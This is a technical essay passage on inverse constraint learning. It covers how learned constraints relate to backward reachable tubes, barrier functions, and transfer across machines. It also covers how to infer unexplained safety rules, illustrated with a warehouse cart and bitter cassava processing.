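*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, *Reinforcement Learning Journal*) makes this argument precise. Two drivers with the same reward have the same best policies if one must stay out of the failure set and the other must stay out of the tube. A policy that never reaches the failure set cannot enter the tube, because every path from the tube ends in failure, and a policy that stays out of the tube also stays out of the failure set, because the tube contains it. Therefore, no number of recordings could show which constraint a driver was given.

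Qadri and colleagues then prove which set an ideal learner returns. They use the game of Kim and colleagues and assume that everyone behaves a little randomly. A learner with no constraint then visits every state now and then, and the expert visits every state outside the tube. If the solver is exact, the first round gives each state $s$ the cost

$$\hat c(s) = \log \frac{\rho_{\text{learner}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{expert}}(s)}$$

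where $\rho$ is how often each of them visits the state. Inside the tube the expert's frequency is zero, so the cost is infinite. Everywhere else it is finite, so the forbidden states are exactly the tube.

If the expert never visited some safe state, such as the side room, the cost there would be infinite too. Qadri and colleagues accept that full coverage is hard to guarantee in practice and suggest using demonstrations of many tasks.

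The proof also depends on disturbances, such as wind, being as bad as possible. The tube includes any state from which the worst possible disturbance would force a failure. In ordinary wind, a demonstrator could pass through the outer part of the tube unharmed, and the learner would then treat those states as allowed.

### Two simulated cars

Qadri and colleagues tested the claim on two simulated cars that had to get past a round obstacle in a wind of up to 0.6 in each direction. The agile car could reverse at 0.9. The sluggish one turned less than half as fast and could reverse at only 0.1, so it could not hold its position against the wind. Experts that had been trained with full knowledge of the obstacle supplied about 200 demonstrations with varied starts and goals.

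The learner forbade a larger region for the sluggish car than for the agile one. For both cars, the learned region resembled the tube that a standard solver computed from the true obstacle. This evidence is mostly visual, because the accuracy scores are labeled as comparisons with the failure set rather than the tube. Qadri and colleagues attribute the misclassified states to gaps in the demonstrations. They limited the number of demonstrations because the learner must train a new policy for every task.

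A machine that can stop or swerve almost instantly has a tube barely larger than its failure set. Qadri and colleagues point out that constraint-learning experiments commonly use such machines, which gives the impression that the learner always recovers the failure set.

### A cart with different brakes

The failure set is the same for every machine, but the tube depends on how the machine moves. Suppose a learner has inferred the tube of the original cart, and the warehouse then buys one that brakes at 4 metres per second squared. The new cart can stop from 4 metres per second in 2 metres, but the learned constraint still forbids that speed within 4 metres of the bay, so the cart will be slower than it needs to be. In a cramped building, a constraint learned from a less agile machine could block every route, and the planning problem would then have no solution, as Qadri and colleagues note.

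An old cart that brakes at only 1 metre per second squared needs 8 metres to stop from the same speed. Whether it stops in time depends on how its controller uses the constraint. A controller that checks only whether the next state is permitted starts braking 4 metres from the bay and enters it at about 2.8 metres per second. A planner that looks further ahead and uses the correct braking rate for the old cart starts braking 8 metres from the bay and stops in time.

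Qadri and colleagues argue that the planner would be overcautious here as well, because it adds its own margin to the one it inherited. The cart example contradicts this. While the old cart brakes from 8 metres away, it never enters the learned region. At 2 metres per second, it still has 2 metres left and the learned constraint requires only 1. The same reasoning applies whenever the old machine's tube lies inside the new machine's, since the new machine also keeps out of the smaller tube if it keeps out of its own. Overcaution should therefore be a problem only when a constraint moves to a more agile machine.

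These are arguments about transfer, which Qadri and colleagues did not test. They compare the tube to a value function, which makes it easier to find a good policy but is tied to one machine, much as a learned reward correction is tied to one task. They suggest collecting demonstrations from machines that move differently, learning a constraint from each, and forbidding only the states that all the constraints forbid. With carts that brake at 1, 2 and 4, the remaining margin is the stopping distance of the cart with the best brakes, which is 2 metres at a speed of 4. The forbidden region comes close to the bay itself only if one of the machines can stop almost at once.

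Another way to remove the margin is to use knowledge of how the demonstrator stays safe. *Inverse Safety Filtering* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies robots that infer constraints by watching one another. Each robot runs a *safety filter*, a program that overrides unsafe commands, and an observer that knows the filter's structure can work backwards from the corrected actions to the constraint. The paper gives sufficient conditions for this inference, proves that it converges, and tests it in simulations and on four-legged robots.

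If an observer sees a cart in the aisle start to brake hard at 4 metres per second, and knows how quickly it can brake, the observer can place the edge of the bay 4 metres ahead. An observer who believed the brakes could manage only 1.6 metres per second squared would place the edge 5 metres ahead, a metre inside the bay. Zhang and colleagues analyse this kind of sensitivity for constraints of known form.

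### Using the margin to control a machine

The tube is often the more useful set for a controller that decides moment by moment. When a moving cart reaches the edge of the bay, no action is left that would keep it out. Engineers therefore use a *control barrier function*, which assigns a number $B(x)$ to each state $x$, with $B \ge 0$ in a set of safe states. In each of those states, some available control $u$ must satisfy

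$$\dot B(x,u) + \alpha(B(x)) \ge 0$$

where $\dot B$ is the rate at which $B$ changes and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. While $B$ is large it may fall, but once it reaches zero it must stop falling. For the cart, $B = d - v^2/4$ works, because full braking keeps it constant. The distance $d$ alone does not, since it keeps falling at the edge of the bay for as long as the cart moves. A safety filter takes the command of an ordinary controller and changes it as little as it can while satisfying the condition.

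In October 2025, Yang and Sibai used inverse constraint learning to train such a function, in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*. Their learner needs safe demonstrations, the machine's dynamics and a reference controller that pursues the task and ignores safety. Training proceeds as follows:

1. Run the reference controller, changing its commands as little as possible to avoid states that the current constraint forbids.
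2. Train a neural network to tell the states on these runs from the states in the demonstrations, and use it as the new constraint.
3. Repeat until the constraint settles, then run the unfiltered reference controller and use the constraint to label each state it visits as safe or unsafe.
4. Train the barrier function on these labels.

The table compares the result with ROCBF, an earlier method that treats the edge of the expert-visited region as unsafe, and with a barrier function trained on the correct labels. Each cell gives the percentage of runs that ended in a collision, then the percentage that reached the goal.

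| Task | ROCBF | Inverse constraint learning | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot around an obstacle | 0.0; 9.8 | 0.0; 80.6 | 0.0; 86.2 |
| Inverted pendulum | 5.0; 95.0 | 0.2; 99.8 | 0.6; 99.4 |
| Car around an obstacle | 69.3; 6.4 | 1.8; 97.6 | 0.3; 99.6 |
| Quadcopter above the ground | 75.0; 0.0 | 17.1; 77.2 | 1.5; 98.0 |

The learned labels were nearly as good as the correct ones on the pendulum and the car, but on the quadcopter they led to more than ten times as many collisions. Part of this gap comes from a shortcut used during training, which replaces the barrier function with a coarse search over possible commands. Without the shortcut, collisions fell to 9.3% and the success rate rose to 87.6%.

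The point robot can stop at any moment, so its tube and its failure set are the same. The learned constraint covered the obstacle, but it also covered distant areas that the demonstrations did not reach. Yang and Sibai warn that the learned set will be too large whenever the expert departs from the reference controller for reasons unrelated to safety. Their results also depend heavily on the threshold between safe and unsafe labels, which they set separately for each task.

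Every machine in these tests had the same dynamics as its demonstrator, so the tube was the right set to learn. *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints* (2025) starts from a safe controller, such as emergency braking in a car, instead of a constraint. The learner does not need the controller's formula. Any optimal solution of its training problem is a valid barrier function, a guarantee that neural networks trained on labelled states lack.

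### Moving a constraint to another body

In 2021, Anwar and colleagues tested whether a learned constraint transfers to other agents. They reasoned that many constraints belong to the environment and apply to every agent in it, as a speed limit applies to every vehicle. They reused the constraint from their four-legged robot Ant, which had learned to stay out of the region where its position $x$ was below −3. The forbidden region was the same in both of their tests.

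The first test changed both the body and the reward. The new agent, Point, was rewarded for moving anticlockwise in a circle of radius 10, part of which lay in the forbidden region. Point has no legs, so its state doesn't include the joint angles that Ant's does. Anwar and colleagues therefore trained another network on Ant using only the $x$ and $y$ position, then applied it to Point. The second test used Ant with two legs disabled and kept the same reward for distance covered.

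In both tests, agents that used the ICRL constraint reached expert-level reward. Agents that used the other two methods had no violations, but they got less reward than an agent that ignored the constraint, even though that agent's runs ended as soon as it entered the region. Anwar and colleagues concluded that the other two methods had forbidden too much. One of them had matched ICRL on the original Ant task.

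Giving the network only position probably helped in the Point test, because without speed as an input it cannot learn a margin that grows with speed. It could still learn a fixed buffer in front of the true limit. The published curves show reward and violations, which are not enough to tell whether the learned limit was at −3 or somewhat before it.

### Moving a constraint to other objects and layouts

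A learned constraint can also contain leftovers of the task that produced it. Jang, Song and Park (2023), in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, try to separate the two. Their learner first infers one overall reward from the demonstrations, as ordinary inverse reinforcement learning does, and then splits it:

$$r = r_p + r_c$$

The task part $r_p$ may use only features the designer has chosen, such as the distance to the goal. The program picks the reward over those features whose policy comes closest to the policy for the whole reward $r$. The remainder $r_c$ acts as the constraint. For a new job, the designer writes a new task reward, and the robot must keep the cost $-r_c$ at every step no higher than the highest cost in the demonstrations. The designer needs to know only which features the original reward could involve.

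The main test used a simulated robot that had to carry an object on a tray without letting it tilt by more than 15 degrees. The learner had 32 demonstrations with a bar-shaped object. The 6,000 test cases kept the same tilt limit but used three types of object. Half had start and goal positions like those in the demonstrations, and half had random ones. With new objects, the method succeeded in up to 89.1% of cases, and its largest lead over the next best method, ICRL, was 72%. ICRL and two other methods did about equally well when the start and goal resembled the demonstrations, but their success rates dropped sharply with the new objects.

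Two more simulations changed the layout. In one, the robot had to stay between 0.1 and 0.15 units from a wall, and in the other it had to press on a surface with a minimum force. Jang and colleagues drew 100 new curves for each, and their method had the lowest violation rate in both. They also measured the correlation between each learned constraint and the true task reward. It was close to zero for their method and high for the others, which supports their explanation that the other constraints contained parts of the old task. On a real robot arm, the method learned from 16 demonstrations with the bar and then carried a T-shaped object without large tilts, though they do not report a success rate.

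*ILCL* (2025) learns rules in temporal logic, a notation that can express order and duration, and tests them in new versions of four simulated environments. Policies that used the learned rules broke the true rules at an average rate of 7.8% (standard deviation 8.7). Their average reward score was 0.86, similar to that of policies that used the true rules. The learned rules differed in form from the true ones but had nearly the same effect.

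Tilt, distance from a wall and contact force mean the same thing for a new object or a new wall, so they are good candidates for transfer. But the 15-degree limit is a margin, since the hazard is that the object falls. A tall, top-heavy object may topple at 10 degrees, and a wide, flat one could tilt much further. A robot that learned the limit from the bar might drop the tall object, and would carry the flat one more carefully than necessary.

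## Requirements whose purpose the learner cannot see

None of the calculations so far depends on the reason for a rule. Scobee and Sastry's program returns the same constraint whether the floor of the bay is weak or the insurance policy excludes the bay. The workers don't need to know the reason either. A new employee who takes the detour on the foreman's orders loses the same 2 minutes as an engineer who takes it after measuring the floor.

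A learner can recover an unexplained rule as easily as an explained one, as long as following the rule makes the demonstrators give something up and the learner can observe what the rule depends on. Requirements whose purpose the learner cannot see often fail one of these conditions. Some also require people to take a step rather than avoid a place.

### Hidden reasons with and without a cost

Both conditions hold in the original warehouse. The learner has a map of the squares but no data on the floor's strength, and ten detours still support a constraint by 1.7 billion to 1. The volunteers who walked around an obstacle were a real example, since the learner inferred its position from their routes with no other information about it.

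If entering the bay would add 5 minutes, the support falls to 1.07 to 1, whatever the reason for the rule. This gap is more dangerous when the rule's purpose is invisible. A designer could add the rule by hand, but has no reason to suspect that it is missing without knowing that the floor is weak.

The known reward must also measure the sacrifice. Suppose the workers wear heavy boots near the loading dock because drums sometimes fall there. The boots are uncomfortable, but nobody walks more slowly in them. If the reward counts only minutes, wearing boots and going without them score the same. As with two equally quick routes, a tie gives little support to a rule when people act out of habit, and most people put on the same boots every morning. Including discomfort in the reward would give stronger evidence from the same recordings.

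### A hazard that the state description omits

Suppose that the floor is sound and the hazard is vapour from drums of solvent in the bay. The learner's state is still only the square on which the worker stands. The learner infers that the bay is off limits, which keeps the robot safe as long as the drums stay there. If the manager moves the drums into the corridor, the robot will keep avoiding the now harmless bay and drive through the vapour. More recordings of the old arrangement would not help, because nobody can express a rule about drums in terms of squares.

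Recordings from both arrangements would at least show that the learner is missing some information. Suppose the workers detour on ten trips while the drums are in the bay, then cross the bay on ten trips after the drums are moved to the corridor. These recordings rule out every hard constraint on the bay or the corridor. A learner that is given only the squares must assign the crossing the same probability on every trip, so it assigns all twenty trips a probability of at most $2^{-20}$, about one in a million. A learner that was also given the drums' location could explain all twenty with one rule, that workers avoid the drums.

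Medical records have the same problem, which Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate with an example. Doctors give treatment A to the 25% of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to the rest, but the records omit blood pressure. An ordinary inverse reinforcement learner might conclude that B is the better treatment and that 25% of the doctors act suboptimally. Benac and colleagues choose to trust the doctors instead, and calculate how much missing information would make their decisions look optimal. Each recorded episode $n$ gets its own adjustment $z_n$ to a shared reward, and the program looks for the smallest adjustments that are enough:

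$$\min_{\theta,\,z}\; \sum_n \lVert z_n \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{n,t} \big\lVert a_{nt} - \pi^*_\theta(z_n, x_{nt}) \big\rVert \le \zeta$$

Here $x_{nt}$ is the recorded observation at time $t$, $a_{nt}$ is the action taken, $\pi^*_\theta$ is the best policy under the adjusted reward, and $\zeta$ is the mismatch the user will tolerate. The program first fits the shared reward with every adjustment at zero, then freezes it, so the adjustments account only for what the recorded data cannot explain. Benac and colleagues report that the adjustments grew in proportion to the missing information, and that leaving out unimportant features did not distort the method's results.

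The method measures how much is missing but does not identify what is missing. The warehouse's designer could learn from it that the twenty trips depend on something unrecorded, but not that the unrecorded thing is solvent. If the recordings came only from the old arrangement, the method would detect no problem, because a penalty on the bay explains every trip and no episode needs an adjustment.

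A learner can also settle on a visible feature that happens to correlate with the hidden one. In a test from *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), people had to move a robot from one position to another while keeping its hand away from their bodies, to avoid spilling coffee on their clothes. The robot had a feature for distance to a laptop but none for distance to a person's body, so it inferred from the demonstrations that it should stay away from the laptop. That rule would protect only people sitting at their laptops.

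A robot can use poor fit to detect that it may be missing a feature. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) describes a robot that estimates how well its features explain a person's input and asks the person to teach it a new feature when this confidence is below a threshold. The twenty warehouse trips would trigger such a request. The laptop would not, at least when its position closely follows the person's, and neither would ten trips around drums that never move.

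According to *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the alarm can also occur when a robot already has the right feature but has learned it in a way that fails in new settings. If the robot responds by adding another feature, its list of features grows without limit and it starts to pick up spurious correlations. The proposed method distinguishes missing features from poorly learned ones and uses more varied training data to fix the poorly learned ones.

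These studies all infer rewards. There appears to be no published experiment that removes the hazard's feature from a constraint learner's inputs and then moves the hazard. In the 2022 benchmark, Liu and colleagues did not tell the learners which feature the true constraint applied to, but the learners did have that feature, which makes the problem much easier. The missing experiment wouldn't be difficult. Someone could train a learner on the motorway rule about gaps without giving it the positions of the other cars, then test it in different traffic. Until someone does, the evidence for this failure in constraint learning is the argument about squares and drums, supported by the laptop result from a neighbouring field.

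This kind of mismatch may be common outside simulators. *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (2018) gives the example of a human driver who thinks in terms of high-level features of the road, while the car learning from them has only cameras and distance sensors.

### A step that must not be skipped

Suppose workers use the solvent at the packing bench, and anyone going there must first touch an earthing post because a spark could ignite the vapour. This rule forbids skipping a step. A worker may stand at the bench only after touching the post, so the worker's square alone does not determine whether they are breaking the rule.

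The post stands on the left side of an aisle three squares wide. To reach it, a worker takes four steps (left, forward, forward and right) instead of two straight ahead. An earlier example used these same four steps to prove that the middle square was forbidden. That proof assumed the worker took the detour to avoid something, but here the worker takes it to fetch something.

Scobee and Sastry's program would make the same mistake twice. Each step takes half a minute, so passing the middle square on either side takes a minute longer than going straight ahead. At $\beta = 1$, each side route is $e^{-1}$, or about 0.37, times as likely as the straight one. Ignoring longer routes, the program predicts that 58% of workers will go straight ahead, 21% will pass on the left and 21% on the right. It first forbids the middle square. Half of the predicted trips now pass on the right, where no recorded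 worker has gone, so it forbids a square there too. The model then predicts the workers' route perfectly. The robot will follow them past the post in this aisle, but it won't go near the post if an errand brings it to the bench from the other side.

The earlier methods could learn the rule if the designer added one bit of memory to the state, to record whether the worker has touched the post. But a designer who doesn't know the rule doesn't know which events to record, and recording every event greatly increases the number of states. Keeping track of whether each of 20 events has happened turns every square into about a million states.

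Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, avoid this by inferring a rule about the whole trip. They call it a *specification*, meaning the set of trips that count as acceptable. The program compares how often the demonstrators satisfy a candidate $\varphi$, written $\bar\varphi$, with how often someone moving at random would, written $\tilde\varphi$. It discards candidates that demonstrators satisfy less often than chance, and gives the others the score

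$$D_{KL}\big(\mathcal{B}(\bar\varphi)\,\|\,\mathcal{B}(\tilde\varphi)\big)$$

where $\mathcal{B}(p)$ is a coin that lands heads with probability $p$ and $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If every demonstration satisfies the candidate, the score is $-\ln\tilde\varphi$, and $N$ demonstrations support the candidate by $(1/\tilde\varphi)^N$ to 1. If a random walker would touch the post before reaching the bench on one trip in ten, five recordings give odds of 100,000 to 1.

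This has the same form as the likelihood ratio for hard constraints, but the comparison is with a random walker instead of an efficient worker. The program doesn't need to know the reward, so it can infer goals as well as prohibitions. It also treats avoiding places that no efficient worker would visit as evidence of a rule, since a random walker would sometimes end up there. This makes it easier to find unexplained safety rules that don't reduce efficiency, but it also makes the program more likely to infer rules that don't exist.

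The experiment used a small grid with coloured tiles. The program was given the requirement that the robot reach a yellow recharging tile without touching red lava. From five demonstrations, it had to infer that a robot that steps on blue water must also visit a brown drying tile before recharging. There were 930 candidate rules, including implausible ones such as a requirement to be wet before entering lava. The program found the exact rule in about 95 seconds, after calculating the random walker's success rate for only 172 candidates. It could skip the rest because, when the same demonstrations satisfy two candidates, the stricter one always scores at least as well.

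The robot had no information about what happens to someone who recharges while wet, so it could not see the rule's purpose. But it could see the colours of the tiles, and the researchers had included the rule in its list of candidates. The warehouse equivalent would be a camera that records workers touching the post and a designer who thought to include "touch this before going there" among the possible rules.

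Later methods need fewer hints. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) learns an *automaton*, a machine with a few memory states that changes state as events happen and accepts or rejects the whole sequence. The program tentatively labels other trips acceptable or unacceptable, searches for a rule that fits the labels, and revises the labels to make the demonstrations more likely. It identified a task from one or two demonstrations.

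*ILCL*, the 2025 method for rules in temporal logic, combines and mutates formulas built from operators such as "always" and "until" instead of choosing from a fixed list. It keeps the formulas that every demonstration satisfies and earlier policies break. In one task, a moving point had to visit a red, a green and a blue region in that order, and nothing in the data explained the order. The comparison methods, which included three that learn constraints on single states and actions, broke the true rules on more than 85.9% of trips in new layouts, with one exception on one task.

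*ILCL* had the lowest violation rates, but its policies still broke the rule on 63.3% of trips when inserting a peg into holes at new angles. Most of this came from small violations and from a training method that does not strictly enforce constraints. The 7.8% average given earlier counts only trips that followed the learned rule, so it measures how close the learned rule was to the true one and leaves out the policy's own failures. All the methods received the features that the true rules involved.

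A step that demonstrators usually take may also be just a preference. In *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (2026), a simulated underwater robot had to visit a school of fish and a shipwreck in either order, avoid coral, and preferably see the shipwreck first. From 1,000 traces, the program recovered an automaton with the correct structure and probabilities within 0.02 of the true ones. When the researchers moved the fish onto the route to the shipwreck, the planned route reached the fish first and still avoided the coral. Frequencies can distinguish a habit from a rule that people never break, but only if people sometimes break the habit.

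### Bitter cassava

Processing bitter cassava before eating it can look like an unexplained requirement, and people have followed it on a very large scale. The root crop is a staple for more than 600 million people. According to *Children's cognitive impairment associated with cassava cyanide*, it contains substances, mainly linamarin, that can be deadly at high doses. Damaging the plant tissue or processing it can release hydrogen cyanide from these substances. *Dietary cyanogen exposure and early child neurodevelopment* reports that soaking the roots for more than 72 hours reduced these substances by 90% and boiling the leaves in water with palm oil reduced them by 99%.

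The best-known result of insufficient processing is *konzo*, a paralysis of the legs. Nzwalo and Cliff (2011), in *Konzo*, describe it as abrupt, irreversible and associated with a diet of poorly processed roots and little protein. Published papers had reported 6,788 cases by 2009, but unofficial reports suggested at least 100,000 in 2000. Epidemics occur during severe food shortages, when people often shorten the processing.

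Suppose a learner watches households prepare the roots in a good year. It knows that they want a filling meal soon, but it knows nothing about cyanide. They could eat today, but they wait three days. Waiting sacrifices a lot of known reward, so it is strong evidence for some rule. The conclusion depends on the type of learner.

If the learner's state records only what is in the pot, the learner cannot infer a ban on cooking unsoaked cassava, because every recording shows cassava roots in the pot and the unsoaked ones look the same. If the designer also records how long each root has been in water, the same learner can infer a ban on cooking roots soaked for less than three days. A learner with history-dependent rules can infer that soaking matters without this addition, provided it can observe the soaking. Either learner would also copy any safety margin, so if the households soak for four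 days where three would do, it will infer a four-day rule.

A reward-only learner would infer that the households like soaked roots, or that eating unsoaked ones carries a penalty that outweighs a three-day wait. These explanations work until food runs short. Eating today then matters much more, and a penalty fitted to a good year may no longer outweigh it, so a robot cook could skip the soaking in the conditions where konzo epidemics occur.

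Recordings from a shortage would mislead every learner. Some households in them soak the roots for a day or less before cooking, so a learner that requires every demonstration to comply will reject a three-day hard constraint and find a weaker rule or none. A learner that infers a budget will conclude that some under-soaked cassava is acceptable. The recordings do not show that these households were hungry and may have had no good choice.

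Learners that watch the consequences would also struggle. *DNA methylation patterns associated with konzo in Sub-Saharan Africa* reports a mean of 0.9 konzo diagnoses per 100,000 people per year. At that rate, a village of 1,000 people would have about one case every 110 years. But cases cluster, and *Revisiting Konzo Risk Factors in Three Areas Differently Affected by Spastic Paraparesis* reports that prevalence in affected areas is usually 1% to 5% and sometimes reaches 20%. So an observer would see almost no cases or an epidemic, depending on where and when they looked.

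Diet also makes it harder to see whether soaking matters. *Konzo prevention in six villages in the DRC* describes outbreaks in Mozambique, Tanzania and the Democratic Republic of Congo in which people of the same ethnic group, living only 5 km from a badly affected community, had almost no konzo. They had much better access to protein, such as fish from the sea or Lake Victoria. Someone who watched only the healthy community could not tell from its health whether soaking was important.

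Konzo develops quickly, in less than a week under the World Health Organization's criteria, but there is also a slower harm that is harder to notice. Otherwise healthy schoolchildren in areas with konzo show cognitive impairment compared with children elsewhere, and a study that followed children exposed to cyanide found a long-term decline in their abilities. Recent research suggests that the harm may begin at about the age of one, when children move from breast milk to cassava porridge. A learner that watches kitchens can't connect a child's difficulties at school with a short soak years earlier, because that takes blood and urine tests and a comparison group.

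### Live rules, obsolete rules and superstitions

In the cassava case, the learner cannot see the good reason for the rule it recovers, so the same procedure would also recover a rule that had no good reason.

Workers in three warehouses with identical floor plans might avoid the same bay for different reasons. In the first, the bay's floor is weak. In the second, the floor was weak until builders repaired it last year, but nobody changed the instructions. In the third, workers believe the bay brings bad luck. If the workers always take the detour, the learner has equally strong evidence for a constraint in all three warehouses, however many trips it records.

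Suppose a designer believes beforehand that 70% of such rules protect against a current hazard, 20% are obsolete and 10% are superstitions. All three explanations give the recordings the same probability, so by Bayes' rule the designer's probabilities for them remain 70%, 20% and 10% after any number of detours. The recordings can make the designer certain that a rule exists, but the designer's beliefs about its purpose come entirely from the prior.

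How much a demonstrator will sacrifice to keep a rule depends on their belief in it and the pressure they are under, so it is not reliable evidence of a hazard. If workers crossed the bay whenever they could save 8 minutes, the rule against crossing might seem to be a mere custom. But families in a famine also shorten the processing that removes cyanide from cassava, and a person who sincerely fears bad luck may never cross the bay, however much time it would save.

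A designer who can't tell the cases apart still has to decide what the robot should do. Keeping the rule adds 2 minutes to each trip. If there is a 5% chance that the hazard is real, dropping the rule is better only if crossing a hazardous bay would do less than 40 minutes' worth of harm on average. If a hazardous floor gives way once in 1,000 crossings, the accident would have to do less than 40,000 minutes' worth of harm, or about four months of one person's working time. An injury or a wrecked robot could easily do more, so obeying the unexplained rule is usually sensible when the delay is this short. The calculation changes if the rule closes the only route to a fire exit.

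### Finding out what a rule is for

The designer can ask the demonstrators. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a method that helps a robot choose its questions. Ordinary methods use one rationality parameter $\beta$ for all of a person's behaviour, while this one gives each feature its own $\beta_i$. A low $\beta_i$ means people's behaviour varies a lot with respect to that feature, so the demonstrations are a weak guide to its importance. The robot also puts the preferences it has inferred into words so people can correct them. In the warehouse, the robot might say it thinks the workers dislike the bay, and a worker might reply that the floor is weak.

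Low variation in behavior doesn't reveal the reason for it, though. Because all the workers avoid the bay, the robot may not ask why. A designer interested in purposes would also want it to ask about burdensome rules that everyone follows. The answer also depends on what the worker knows. The foreman may have died, and a worker in the warehouse with the repaired floor would sincerely say that the floor is weak.

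*Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020) combines demonstrations with teachers' assessments of the robot's own attempts, for tasks whose rules depend on what happened earlier. A teacher who sees the robot reach the bench without touching the post can mark the attempt unacceptable, which corrects the false inference about forbidden squares. But a superstitious teacher would also mark down a trip through the bay, so assessments show more clearly what the rule is without showing whether it protects anybody.

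Consequences are the most direct evidence of a hazard, but they are the hardest to collect when people obey the rule. If nobody enters the bay, the accident book will be empty whether the floor is weak or sound. Even a few violations don't help much if accidents are rare. An observer would need about 3,000 crossings without an accident to be 95% confident that the risk per crossing is below 1 in 1,000. Measuring the floor would be much quicker, but someone would first have to suspect that the floor is the problem.

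Observing varied tasks helps the learner distinguish some explanations better than observing more trips on the same route. If workers also avoid solvent in the yard and in the delivery van, a rule about solvent becomes more likely than one about the bay. Recordings from before and after the repair would show whether the detour ended when the hazard did. The learner must be able to observe the solvent for the first comparison and know the date of the repair for the second. Both comparisons also depend on the demonstrators, because workers who hold the same superstition wherever they work will avoid the same things everywhere.

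The remaining source is general knowledge about the world, which some recent work takes from language models. *L\*LM* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues, 2024) returns to the robot that must dry off before recharging. A person describes the task in words but forgets to mention the drying rule. Two demonstrations on an 8 by 8 grid hint at the rule, because the robot detours to a drying tile after slipping into the water. The program queries the language model about particular sequences of tiles, such as whether it is acceptable to visit blue and then yellow, and the model outputs yes, no or unsure. The program uses these outputs to narrow down the possible automata, and the demonstrations to check and correct them.

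When the program did not query the language model, it failed to find a rule that explained the demonstrations as compactly as the true one. With enough queries, many runs found the true rule exactly, and others found rules nearly indistinguishable from it on that grid. Even when the description included the drying rule, the program needed 5 to 15 rounds of analysing the demonstrations to find a good automaton. When the description omitted the rule, the better of two search methods largely compensated by using the demonstrations. Letting the model answer "unsure" also helped considerably, because a model forced to choose yes or no added restrictions that neither the description nor the demonstrations supported.

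The experiment used one grid and Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, a model far weaker than those of 2026, so the number of rounds is weak evidence of how many a current system would need. The more lasting finding is that the language model contributed common knowledge, while the demonstrations contributed the rule that the description omitted. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues warn that the model's common sense may be a "double-edged sword" when rules are nuanced or counter-intuitive, and that demonstrations can then correct it.

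*Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (2025) goes further and expresses both the inferred constraints and the reward in ordinary language. It learns them from text demonstrations and from interaction with an environment. In a proof-of-concept test of navigating a world described in text, the method handled changed conditions and adversarial prompts better than standard training on human feedback did. A rule in words could mention solvent even when the original map had only squares, as long as the demonstrations or the environment's descriptions mention it.

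How much a language model can help depends on whether anyone has written about the hazard. The danger of unsoaked cassava is in the medical literature, so a model trained on that literature could suggest why households wait three days. It could also suggest solvent vapour as a plausible reason for avoiding a bay full of drums. But no text explains why the workers in one particular warehouse avoid an empty bay, and the model might offer a fluent reason whether they are avoiding a weak floor or following a superstition. Its suggestion is still useful if somebody can test it. If the model suggests a weak floor, the manager can have an engineer measure the floor, and the measurement will distinguish the three warehouses that the recordings could not.
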